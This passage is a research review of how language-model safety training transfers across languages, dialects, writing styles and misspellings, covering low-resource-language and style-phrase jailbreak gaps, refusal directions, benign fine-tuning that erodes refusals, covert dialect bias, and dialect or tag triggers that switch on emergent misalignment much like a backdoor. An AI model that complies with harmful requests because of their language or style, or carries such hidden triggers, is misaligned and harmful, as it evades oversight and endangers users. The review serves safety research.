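The GPT-4 results are old, and developers have since closed some of the gaps. When Yong and colleagues tested the encoding that had worked for Wei and colleagues, in 2023, it succeeded on only 0.2% of requests, probably because OpenAI had already trained against it. The more recent Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to about 98% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. However, all seven languages have large written literatures and many millions of speakers.

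The gap is still large in smaller models and less common languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages (more than 1% of the archive), 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in low-resource languages (less than 0.1%).

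| Model | Refusals, high-resource | Refusals, low-resource | Rough transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 0.74 |

The ratios assume that the models refused nothing before safety training and that this training was entirely in high-resource languages. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so the ratios are useful only for comparing the models with one another. Gemma's safety training carried over about twice as well as the others', although all three models are similar in size. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they weren't simply refusing at random.

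The amount of text in a language only partly explains how often models give unsafe answers in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, put 572 harmful requests to the same three models in 14 languages. The models did worst in Yoruba, a West African language, giving unsafe answers to 57 to 83% of the requests. But Llama also gave unsafe answers to 25% of the requests in Japanese, one of the most common languages on the web, and 29% in Korean, compared with 2.4% in Spanish and 3.5% in German. Gemma's rate in Japanese was only 5.4%.

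Even so, a systematic review identifies pretraining as the main bottleneck. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) covers 50 studies selected from about 1,500 papers. It concludes that refusals learned in English transfer poorly to low-resource languages, and that safety training mainly helps in languages the model already knows well. This is plausible, but languages with little pretraining text also tend to have little safety data, so it's hard to separate the two causes.

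Some of the reviewed studies trained models directly in a local variety. In one, fine-tuning and preference training in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, cut toxic output by 99%. In another, naively translated training data made a content filter for Singapore worse. So safety training can work well in a non-standard variety when developers have suitable data in that variety. The review also found that translating English safety tests often changes what the harm is, so some of the measured gap may come from the tests.

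Developers now treat this as a practical problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists translation, transliteration, dialect and mixed-language prompts among the things that can change a model's behaviour and expose weaknesses in its safeguards (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

### A shared but weaker signal for harm

A model may answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and still doesn't refuse. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the models' internals.

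The usual method starts from the model's internal vectors. Researchers average the vectors for a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction *v* that points from harmless towards harmful. The harm score of a new request is the extent of its own vector *h* along that direction:

harm score = *h* · *v*.

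Wang and colleagues calculated such a direction from English requests. When they removed it from a model's internal vectors, the model largely stopped refusing in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests had the same effect. In Yoruba, where Gemma already answered 57% of harmful requests, removing the English direction raised the rate to 87%. So the refusals Gemma did give in Yoruba relied largely on the same internal signal as its refusals in English. However, the researchers calculated each direction only from requests that the model was inclined to refuse, so the result is better evidence of how refusal works when it occurs than of what happens with requests that never trigger it.

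Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to harmful and harmless requests lying closer together inside the model in languages other than English. Aziz and colleagues tested this by scoring requests for harm along a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages. They measured how often a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one in the same language (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This measure was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower harm scores overall.

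Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses any request that scores above 5 for harmfulness. In English, harmless requests score about 2 and harmful ones about 8, so the cut-off works. In Yoruba, harmless requests score about 0 and harmful ones about 4. The scores still separate the two groups, but the model answers the harmful requests too because they score below 5.

Aziz and colleagues found support for this account when they added more of the harm direction to the model's vectors. Refusals in low-resource languages recovered, but only with a larger addition than in high-resource ones. They then built a small classifier that strengthens the direction for requests it considers harmful and removes it for the rest. They adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 points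 to 54.5, without retraining the model. Some requests still got answers after the direction was strengthened, so a misplaced cut-off can't be the whole explanation.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) similarly concludes that Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, has weaker refusals in those languages for reasons other than a failure to detect harm. In its middle layers, the harm directions for English and Indian languages are nearly parallel (a cosine of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction).

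The main evidence against a shared signal comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English signal survives in each. Let *r*en be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, and *r*new the same difference in the other language. Then

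retained signal = (*r*en · *r*new) / (*r*en · *r*en) × 100%.

In the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, nearly every model-language pair retained less than 10%, and several figures were negative. The one clear exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

This result can be consistent with the seemingly contradictory one from Aziz and colleagues, who included Swahili and Amharic among their languages, because the two studies used different measures. If harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English and only 1 point above them in Hausa, the retained signal is 10%. A classifier could still tell the Hausa requests apart if scores within each group varied by much less than a point. Negative figures are harder to explain, because harmful requests then score slightly lower for harmfulness than harmless ones. Different methods may be responsible. For Llama, Oppong and colleagues used layer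 16 and a direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and a direction from ten languages, and the two teams used different sets of requests.

On balance, the evidence favours a shared signal that is too weak in low-resource languages. When Aziz and colleagues changed the signal, refusals changed too, whereas Oppong and colleagues measured only internal vectors, not the models' replies.

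In Oppong and colleagues' data, native speakers rewrote the literal translations in wording that sounded natural in their communities. The harm directions for the literal and rewritten versions were almost parallel, with cosines of 0.95 or more, while switching from English to another language changed the direction far more. Misspelling is also a change within a language, so there is some reason to expect it to behave more like rewording than like translation. Heavy distortion may be different, because it breaks up tokens in a way that natural rewording doesn't.

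*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found that models use highly similar internal features across languages and convert them into a specific language only in the later layers. According to *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), fewer than 0.3% of a model's neurons jointly control safe behaviour across languages. Disabling these neurons weakened safety, and strengthening them made refusals more consistent between languages. Training in one language should affect behaviour in others if it changes these shared parts, but training that changes only the parts that recognise a particular form of text may affect only that form.

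### Training effects that cross languages

The effects of other kinds of training also carry over between languages, but unevenly. Training a model in English to produce less toxic text can reduce toxicity in other languages, but some models improve little in languages very different from English, such as Chinese and Hindi. In one set of experiments, harmful fine-tuning in a single language broke a model's safety training in all its languages.

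*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 paper, tests whether the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues produced with insecure code carries over between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya models with 3.35 billion parameters on harmful English text, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The models became misaligned in all eight languages, but to different degrees. They appear to have a shared internal direction for misalignment, and the misalignment was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlap more with that direction.

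This is similar to the question of spelling, because the harmful training text was in one form and the tests were in others. If overlap determines transfer, training on lightly misspelled English should transfer well to clean English, since a model's early layers often turn a misspelled word into something close to the original. Training on text in an unfamiliar code should transfer less. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly.

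Weak language ability could also explain some of the unevenness. A small model may write Yoruba too poorly to express a misaligned view clearly, and a judge would then score the answer as incoherent or harmless. The Cohere Labs team found this problem in the same model family. After they fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmful English data, 44 to 45% of its replies to mixed-language prompts were confused. The rise in harmful replies also depended heavily on the training settings. It was sharp after only 50 examples with one setting and much smaller with another. Comparing languages from a single training run could therefore easily be misleading.

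Even harmless training data can change how often a model refuses requests. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that the size of the change depends on both the training language and the test language, and that compliance with adversarial prompts rose fourfold in some cases. Fine-tuning in a new or invented language can also weaken safety, according to a study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed.

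Developers can try to make safe behaviour carry over between languages. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* adds a term to the training objective that pushes the internal vectors for the same prompt in different languages to point in the same direction. The method needs translated prompts but no model answers in the low-resource languages, and it improved safety across languages with limited effect on general performance. Kojima and colleagues' training method for typos uses a similar idea. A developer could in principle combine the two methods, so that a refusal learned in clean English also applies to misspelled versions of the request.

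### Dialect and misspelling as cues about the writer

An unfamiliar code, language or dialect can make a request harder for a model to read or unlike the examples in its safety training. Dialect and spelling can also affect the model's behaviour by suggesting who wrote the text.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the more recent models gave much more favourable descriptions, because preference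 training had reduced their open prejudice but not their hidden prejudice.

This is another case in which a value did not carry over from one form of text to another, and it involves no harmful requests or attempts to evade safeguards. The models had learned to speak fairly about a group when the text named it, but not when only the grammar indicated the group. The models in that study, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old, so its exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

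Models still don't treat the two dialects alike. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given the beginning of a text in African American English, the models preferred to continue it in Standard American English. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference in every model. Adding a dialect direction to the models' internal vectors reduced the bias and worked 5 to 20 times better than instructing them.

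Wu and colleagues' audit measured how models continue text and didn't train them on any values, but it suggests a complication for training in dialect. In training, a model makes larger adjustments for text to which it assigns a low probability. When it learns from advice in African American English, some of those adjustments will probably go towards the dialect's grammar and wouldn't be needed for the same advice in standard English. Two models, one trained in each variety, could therefore learn the same advice but change in different ways. A model might also learn to link the dialect with a behaviour, a possibility that *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* raises in connection with emergent misalignment.

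A fair experiment would need texts that match in meaning. Wu and colleagues built a collection of 17,479 tweets in African American English, each with a version in standard English and a translation back into the dialect. When three native speakers checked the meanings, agreement was 83%. That is good for tweets, which are short and full of slang, but it leaves quite a few doubtful pairs.

Typos can have a similar effect to dialect. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT added typos and extra spaces to patients' messages to medical models, or made the language more uncertain or dramatic, without changing the medical facts. These changes made the models roughly 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Patients who type badly or write in a second language could therefore get worse advice about the same symptoms.

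There are two possible explanations. The typos may have made the symptoms harder for the models to read, so they gave less weight to serious ones. Or the models may have associated that style of writing with people who worry too much or whose complaints are minor. Marcuzzi and colleagues' results on learner errors fit the first explanation, since accuracy fell mostly where a model needed to read carefully to overcome a stereotype. Hofmann and colleagues' results make the second credible. An experimenter could distinguish between them by first asking the model to list the patient's symptoms. If it listed them all correctly from the misspelled message and still advised the patient to stay at home more often, poor reading would be an unlikely cause.

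## What harmless training text in an unusual form does to safety

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on harmless text in one particular form. A law firm may want a model that drafts legal documents, and a charity may want one that answers in a minority language. Such text teaches nothing about values. If the same harmless content weakens a model's safety more in one form than in another, the form is causing the difference.

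### Style phrases in harmful requests

The best-controlled evidence concerns style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split harmful requests from seven safety tests into a style phrase and a harmful core, using only words from the original request. In "create a list of chemical warfare agents", for example, the style phrase is "create a list of". A second model checked the results. This produced 2,134 requests, each with and without its style phrase.

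When the style phrase was present, 28 of 32 models gave more unsafe answers in the first version of the paper, as did nearly all of 36 models in the final version. Mistral's models showed the largest increases, and Llama and Gemma models the smallest. Models that paid more attention to the style phrase than to the harmful core tended to do worse (a rank correlation of 0.57), but a model's size and release date made no significant difference.

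The problem with this comparison is that removing the phrase can also remove the request. "Chemical warfare agents" is only a topic, and a model could respond safely by defining it. The final version partly solves this by adding style phrases to 50 harmful cores instead. Asking for Shakespearean English raised the unsafe-answer rate by an average of 28.7 percentage points, a news story by 13.4, a poem by 10.2 and a list by only 1.5.

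### Training on harmless lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning creates the link between style and unsafe answers. If nearly every "create a list" request in the training data is harmless, a model may associate the phrase with harmless requests. The public fine-tuning data for the OLMo models fits this idea, since the style phrases that made unsafe answers more common overlapped more with that data than other style phrases did.

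To test the idea directly, the researchers took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set, and wrote each in six forms. One form keeps the original wording, which varies in style, and another is style-free, such as "Explain the role of analytics in marketing". The other four ask for a list or a poem, at the start or end of the instruction. GPT-4o wrote a suitable answer to each version. The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on each styled set, on the style-free set, and on half-and-half mixtures, and tested every model on the harmful requests in all six forms.

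Unsafe answers became more common after every kind of training and in every test form, so some of the damage did not depend on a particular style. But the increase was much larger when the training and test styles matched, and it was already clear within the first half of the training data. Mixing in style-free examples largely removed this extra increase. Training on lists did the most damage overall, including on tests in other styles, while training on the varied original wording did the least.

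A larger experiment used 10,000 harmless examples per style. The table shows how many percentage points the unsafe-answer rate changed on harmful requests written in the same style as the training data.

| Model | List | Poem | Shakespearean English | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +26.9 | +29.1 | −6.0 | +11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +28.0 | +39.4 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7.5 | +28.2 | +16.0 | +2.9 |

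The list column is the most informative because asking for a list hardly affected the models before this training, but afterward the Llama model's unsafe-answer rate for list requests was 28 points higher. Qwen's one improvement, on harmful requests for Shakespearean English, is less impressive than it looks because the original model already answered more than half of them.

Two further styles gave very different results. After the Llama model trained on harmless news stories, its unsafe-answer rate rose by about 40 points on harmful requests for news stories, but by only 0.8 points on the original harmful requests. After it trained on harmless legal documents, the rate rose by about 60 points on harmful requests for legal documents and 52 points on the original ones. The transfer ratios are therefore about 0.02 for news and 0.9 for legal documents, though these are rough because different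 judge models graded the two kinds of request. A developer who tested the news model with only ordinary requests would have missed almost the entire change. It is not clear why the effect spread so much further after legal training than after news training.

The same experiment on a version of the Llama model trained to reason before answering produced rises of only 6.3 points for news and 1.3 for legal documents. Reasoning may have protected this model, or the model may have been less safe to begin with.

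### Wording, meaning and the first few words

To test whether models learn to react to the exact words "create a list" or to the idea of a list, Xiao and colleagues changed the wording between training and testing. Unsafe answers still rose significantly when harmful requests asked for a list in different words. They rose considerably less when the requests shared wording with the training data but didn't ask for the same style. The models were therefore responding mainly to the phrase's meaning.

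The experiment is therefore weak evidence about spelling, since a typo doesn't call for a different kind of answer the way a request for a poem does. The researchers didn't test whether a model could also learn to associate harmless requests with the internal signal of bad spelling that Lee and Lee detected.

The first words of an answer may also matter. A refusal usually starts with something like "I can't help", so a model that has learned to start every answer with a line of verse may be less likely to refuse. Training on misspelled answers would also change the first tokens. One of the defences that Xiao and colleagues tested limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. It kept the changes for Qwen and Llama below one percentage point in all four styles in the table, although Gemma's rate for Shakespearean English still rose by 26.7 points. However, the defence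 often made the models learn the new style less well, so part of its benefit may come from weaker training.

### Fifty matching refusals

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to the 10,000 harmless examples. These requests match the style of the rest of the training data, so a model that learns from harmless poems, for example, also sees a few harmful requests for poems and learns to refuse them.

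Matching the style of the safety examples to the training text made the most difference for poems. With ordinary safety examples, the rise was still 8.0 points for Qwen, 16.6 for Llama and 19.4 for Gemma. With SafeStyle, all three models ended slightly safer than they started. Both remedies worked well for Llama on lists, so refusals in one style sometimes carry over to another.

SafeStyle had its largest effect on Qwen's answers to harmful requests that asked for Shakespearean English, lowering the unsafe-answer rate by 50.5 points. The model evidently still answered many harmless Shakespearean requests rather than refusing them all, since its answer-quality score on them rose by 6.5 points. The score rose by 12.2 points without SafeStyle, so the model may have become somewhat too cautious.

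The remedy takes little effort once a developer knows which style needs protecting. That style is easy to identify when the training data consists of 10,000 poems, but harder when the data mixes styles or has an unusual feature that nobody thought to check, such as bad spelling.

### Harmless instructions in a new language or script

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) used forms much further from ordinary English. They fine-tuned copies of a Llama 3 chat model on about 52,000 harmless instructions and answers. One copy was trained on a translation into Newari, a language of Nepal with little digital text, another on reversed Newari, and a third on English with its letters replaced by new ones. They then gave each copy 100 harmful requests in English and in its new form, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Two more copies were also trained on translations between English and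 the new form.

| Training data | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in the new form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Reversed Newari | 28 | 65 |
| Substituted letters | 32 | 59 |
| Newari with translation pairs | 44 | 49 |
| Reversed Newari with translation pairs | 42 | 67 |

Every copy gave more unsafe answers in its new form than in English. This gap could simply be the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, because the original model had never learned to refuse in forms it could not read. Only the English results can show whether the training also weakened refusals the model already had.

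Translation pairs raised the number of unsafe English answers from 32 to 44 out of 100 for Newari and from 28 to 42 for reversed Newari. A judge model also rated the harmful English answers as more detailed and usable. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that training only in the new form suppresses the model's use of English, and that the pairs let it draw on its English knowledge again. It is odd that this would make English answers less safe, since most of the model's safety training was in English too. The differences are also somewhat uncertain. The paper reports the change as significant, but a simple test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the increase from 32 to 44.

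To look for a cause, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that shows which token a model would choose if it stopped at a given layer. They asked four of the models 51 harmful questions in the new forms and followed the first 100 tokens of each answer through the model's 32 layers. The new form became more probable only from about layer 25. English tokens were more probable in safe answers than in unsafe ones, so the researchers concluded that safety depends on English in the late layers and that a late switch to the new form bypasses that safety.

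Their own data gives some reasons to doubt this. The models trained with translation pairs favoured English tokens more strongly than the other models did, yet they gave more unsafe answers. Refusing could also cause the preference for English, since a model that has begun to refuse may fall back on the English wording it learned in safety training. The researchers only observed the probability of English tokens, and raising or lowering it directly would help to show whether it affects refusal.

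The ranking of the forms is just as uncertain. On the 100 requests, reversed Newari looked much less safe than Newari, but on the 51 questions, the Newari model gave 36 unsafe answers and the reversed Newari model gave 14. The questions differed and the judge saw only the beginning of each answer, but since the two tests ranked the forms in opposite orders, these results can't show that stranger forms do more damage.

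The paper's main weakness is that it doesn't report how often the original model, or a copy trained on the same instructions in ordinary English, answered the English requests unsafely. If the original model had answered 5 of the 100 requests unsafely and the English-trained copy 30, the new languages would have added almost no unsafe answers in English. If the English-trained copy had also answered only 5 unsafely, the new languages would explain nearly the whole increase.

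### Safety losses in ordinary prose

Experiments on unusual text need a plain-English comparison because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the text is in plain English. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless examples made chat models more willing to answer harmful requests, and later researchers have often found the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o mini that produced threats and sexual insults after training on Dolly, an ordinary public instruction set, whereas the original model did not. The study also compared the harmfulness of five models trained in nearly the same way, a sensible precaution because a difference between two single training runs may be due to chance.

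*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of ordinary prose can be. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models on sets of 1,000 examples that were acceptable in their own setting. One set recommended selecting farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. They then asked the models about equality between people, where the same kind of advice would be discriminatory. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

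| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Facts about dangerous feats | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage was mostly limited to the matching subject. On the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues used to detect emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. A general safety test would therefore have missed most of the problem.

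These figures show that the effect can happen but not how often, because Bakman and colleagues deliberately wrote test questions that resemble the training examples. They found a milder version in real data. They picked out 391 harmless Dolly examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these led to more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

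Rewording the test questions reduced the misaligned answers but left the rates well above their starting levels. As in Xiao and colleagues' result for lists, shared wording helps a behaviour spread, but shared meaning can be enough. In both studies, a few dozen examples fixed the problem if they addressed it specifically. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably prevent the privacy problem, while 50 good examples about users' privacy brought the rate back to its original level.

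The likely mechanism is also relevant to written form. The original models represented the training and test questions with very similar vectors. Training moved both sets of vectors in similar directions, so the test questions also triggered behaviour learned from the training questions. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misaligned answers became much less common in most settings.

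Questions in the same unusual form may likewise have similar vectors, whatever their subject. This could explain why training on harmless poems weakened refusals of harmful requests for poems. The same could happen with bad spelling, because Lee and Lee found that typos shift a model's vectors in much the same direction across questions. The effect would depend on how large that shift is compared with the difference between the vectors of harmless and harmful questions.

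### How much of the loss comes from the form

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* includes the comparison models that *Tongue-Tied* lacks. It trained small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in English and in eight translations, ran each training three times, and also tested the original models. The table shows the percentage of 440 harmful English requests that three of the models answered.

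| Model | Before training | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Where training makes a model less safe, these figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from the form. Let *r*start be the unsafe-answer rate before training, *r*plain the rate after training in ordinary English, and *r*form the rate after training in the other form. Then

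share due to form = (*r*form − *r*plain) ÷ (*r*form − *r*start).

Changing the training data from English to Hindi accounts for about 24% of Gemma's loss of safety (11.3/46.6) and about 76% of Llama's (12.1/16.0). The rest would have occurred with English data.

The share of the safety loss due to unusual form also depends on how strongly the researchers train the model. With gentler training, it was about 0.05 for Gemma and 0.94 for Llama, and Portuguese training harmed Gemma less than English training did. For a larger Llama with 8 billion parameters, English training weakened safety more than Hindi training did. The smallest Qwen became safer after training in any of the three languages, but it also started answering fewer harmless requests, so it was probably getting worse at following instructions. An unusual form can therefore account for most of a safety loss or almost none of it,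 and can even cause a smaller loss than ordinary English.

Training on harmless text in an unusual form does not always weaken safety most in that form. After Portuguese training, Gemma answered 60.3% of the harmful requests in Portuguese, up from 17.7%, which resembles the matching effect that Xiao and colleagues found for style. But after Hindi training, Llama answered fewer harmful requests in Hindi (13.7%, down from 23.0%) and more in English.

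Comprehension may explain some of this, since a model that learns little from badly written text may also become only slightly less safe. When the researchers tested the smallest Gemma and Llama models in the language each was trained on, training tended to raise unsafe answers more in languages with plenty of online text than in languages with little. Irish had the least online text and the worst translations, with reviewers marking 17% of a sample as inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for the other languages. It was also the only language in which training did not sharply raise the smallest Gemma's unsafe-answer rate.

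None of these studies used misspelled training text, and nobody appears to have trained a chat model on misspelled harmless instructions and then measured its refusals. The closest evidence is Alajrami and colleagues' results with damaged instructions, which are mildly reassuring, but they tested the models only on clean prompts. If bad spelling works like a style, safety would fall most when the harmful requests are misspelled too.

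## Spelling, dialect or wording as a switch for learned behaviour

Xiao and colleagues found that training a Llama model on harmless news stories made it much less safe on harmful requests for news stories but hardly less safe on ordinary harmful requests. Asking for a news story had become an unintended trigger for unsafe behaviour. Misspelled training text could create a trigger in the same way, because training data rarely shows whether a learned behaviour should apply to all text or only to text written the same way.

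### How a lesson divides between content and form

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose that two adjustable numbers control how often a model gives bad answers: *b*, which affects all text, and *w*, which affects only distorted text. Both start at zero, and

log-odds of a bad answer = −6 + *b* + *w* · *f*,

where *f* is 1 for distorted text and 0 for clean text. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A value of −6 means that 0.25% of answers are bad, 0 means 50%, and +2 means 88%.

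Suppose we then train the model only on bad answers in distorted text, until the log-odds there reach +2. This requires *b* and *w* to add up to 8. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. Raising *b* has the same effect on distorted text as raising *w*, so the two rise together and stop at 4 each. The log-odds in clean text are then −2. The model gives bad answers 88% of the time in distorted text and 12% in clean text, a transfer ratio of 0.13.

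If the developer also trains on clean examples with good answers, the log-odds for clean text fall back towards −6. *b* then moves towards 0, and *w* must rise towards 8 to keep distorted text at +2. The model still gives bad answers 88% of the time in distorted text, but only 0.25% of the time in clean text, so the problem doesn't show up in tests written in clean prose. In the toy model, even a small share of clean examples has this effect if training goes on long enough.

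The split also depends on how strongly the distortion registers in the model. If *f* is 2, *w* grows twice as fast as *b* and takes more of the credit. When all the training text is distorted, *b* ends at 8/(1 + *f*²), which gives these results:

| Strength of the signal (*f*) | Bad answers in distorted text | Bad answers in clean text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.2% |

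A few typos might correspond to the first row and dense leetspeak to the last.

This example simplifies a real network, which has billions of adjustable numbers and no ready-made *f*. But Lee and Lee's classifier could detect typos from a model's internal vectors, so something like *f* is available to further training. The same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. A model that learns honesty only from leetspeak, while also training on clean text that doesn't teach it, could end up honest mainly in leetspeak.

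### Dialect as a trigger

*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* tried both kinds of training on Qwen2.5-14B, with dialect in place of spelling. The researcher wrote pairs of open-ended questions like those of Betley and colleagues, one in standard English and one in African American English, and added background to each to make the dialect easier to recognise. The model answered every version ten times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment.

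Before any further training, the scores for the two dialects were nearly identical. Other models have shown hidden prejudice when judging speakers of the dialect, but this model's answers to these questions didn't show it. Any later gap between the dialects should therefore come from the training.

The next model tested was a version that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, all of it in standard English. On most questions, it gave better-aligned answers in African American English than in standard English, so the effect of the training seems to have transferred only weakly to the other dialect. The exceptions were two questions, one about ruling the world and one about a husband. The model need not have recognised the dialect as such, because *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that this kind of training generally has less effect on prompts whose representations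 inside the model are less similar to those of the training data.

In the third part, the researcher trained the model on about 7,000 examples. Half paired requests in African American English with bad medical advice, and half paired requests in standard English with good advice. All the answers were in standard English. The trained model then scored considerably lower on the African American English version of every test question, but it still gave some misaligned answers to three of the questions when they were asked in standard English.

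This experiment is the most direct evidence that a way of writing, spread across a whole message, can control whether a model behaves well, but it used a small set of questions and one model family. Language models also wrote the dialect versions, and in the published example "urgently" becomes "ASAP", which is casual English but not specific to the dialect. The trained model may therefore have reacted to informality rather than dialect, and a third set of questions in casual standard English would have tested this. The experiment also paired the bad advice only with African American English. Pairing it with standard English instead would show whether African American English is an easier trigger for bad behaviour because of associations the model already has.

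*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) separated the effect of African American English itself in prompts from the effect of the race it suggests to a model. The text's reading level significantly affected the answers in eight of nine comparisons. The race the model inferred significantly affected them in three of the six comparisons that allowed an estimate.

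### More harmless data, less transfer

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions from Dolly plus a few requests in African American English with answers based on racist stereotypes. An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of the models' answers to matching prompts in the two dialects.

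The scores were usually higher in African American English. The table compares two settings, each with 200 harmful examples. The transfer ratios use models trained only on harmless examples as the baseline.

| Model | Toxicity with 4,000 harmless examples (African American / standard English) | Transfer ratio | Toxicity with 15,000 harmless examples (African American / standard English) | Transfer ratio |
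| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.8 / 11.5 | 0.48 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.5 / 2.1 | 0.90 | 24.1 / 1.9 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 / 4.9 | 0.33 | 20.0 / 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.1 / 4.5 | 0.12 | 2.4 / 1.8 | none |

The last ratio is missing because the 3-billion-parameter Llama's toxicity in African American English fell below its starting score of 5.3. In the other three models, the ratio was lower with more harmless data. The toy model predicts this, since the extra examples teach good behaviour only in standard English.

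The individual scores are too erratic to rely on heavily. The larger Llama's score in African American English was 16.6 with 50 harmful examples among 15,000 harmless ones, but only 1.5 with 100. With 200, the smaller Llama scored 27 times as high as the larger one, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The learned behaviour also concerned the group whose dialect served as the trigger, so the models may have learned it more readily because the pretraining data already linked the two. Training on bad medical advice, as in the Qwen study, better isolates the effect of the text's form.

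### Triggers without any good examples

In the toy model, some bad behaviour also appears on clean text unless the training includes examples of good behaviour on clean text. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether real models need such examples too. He fine-tuned three models only on harmful advice. Every request ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every answer followed it. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the usual eight open questions, without and with that instruction.

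| Harmful advice about | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.0% / 22.8% | 0.2% / 13.0% | 1.0% / 12.2% |
| Extreme sports | 2.5% / 25.0% | 1.3% / 8.8% | 2.5% / 26.3% |
| Finance | 16.3% / 40.0% | 13.8% / 21.3% | 6.3% / 32.5% |

If the untrained models gave no misaligned answers, the transfer ratios are at most 0.08 for medicine, 0.10 to 0.14 for sports, and 0.19 to 0.65 for finance. The models trained on bad medical advice behaved almost perfectly without the tags, although they saw no good examples in training. Tags that appear in both the request and the answer are an extremely conspicuous signal, and a very strong signal has the same effect in the toy model.

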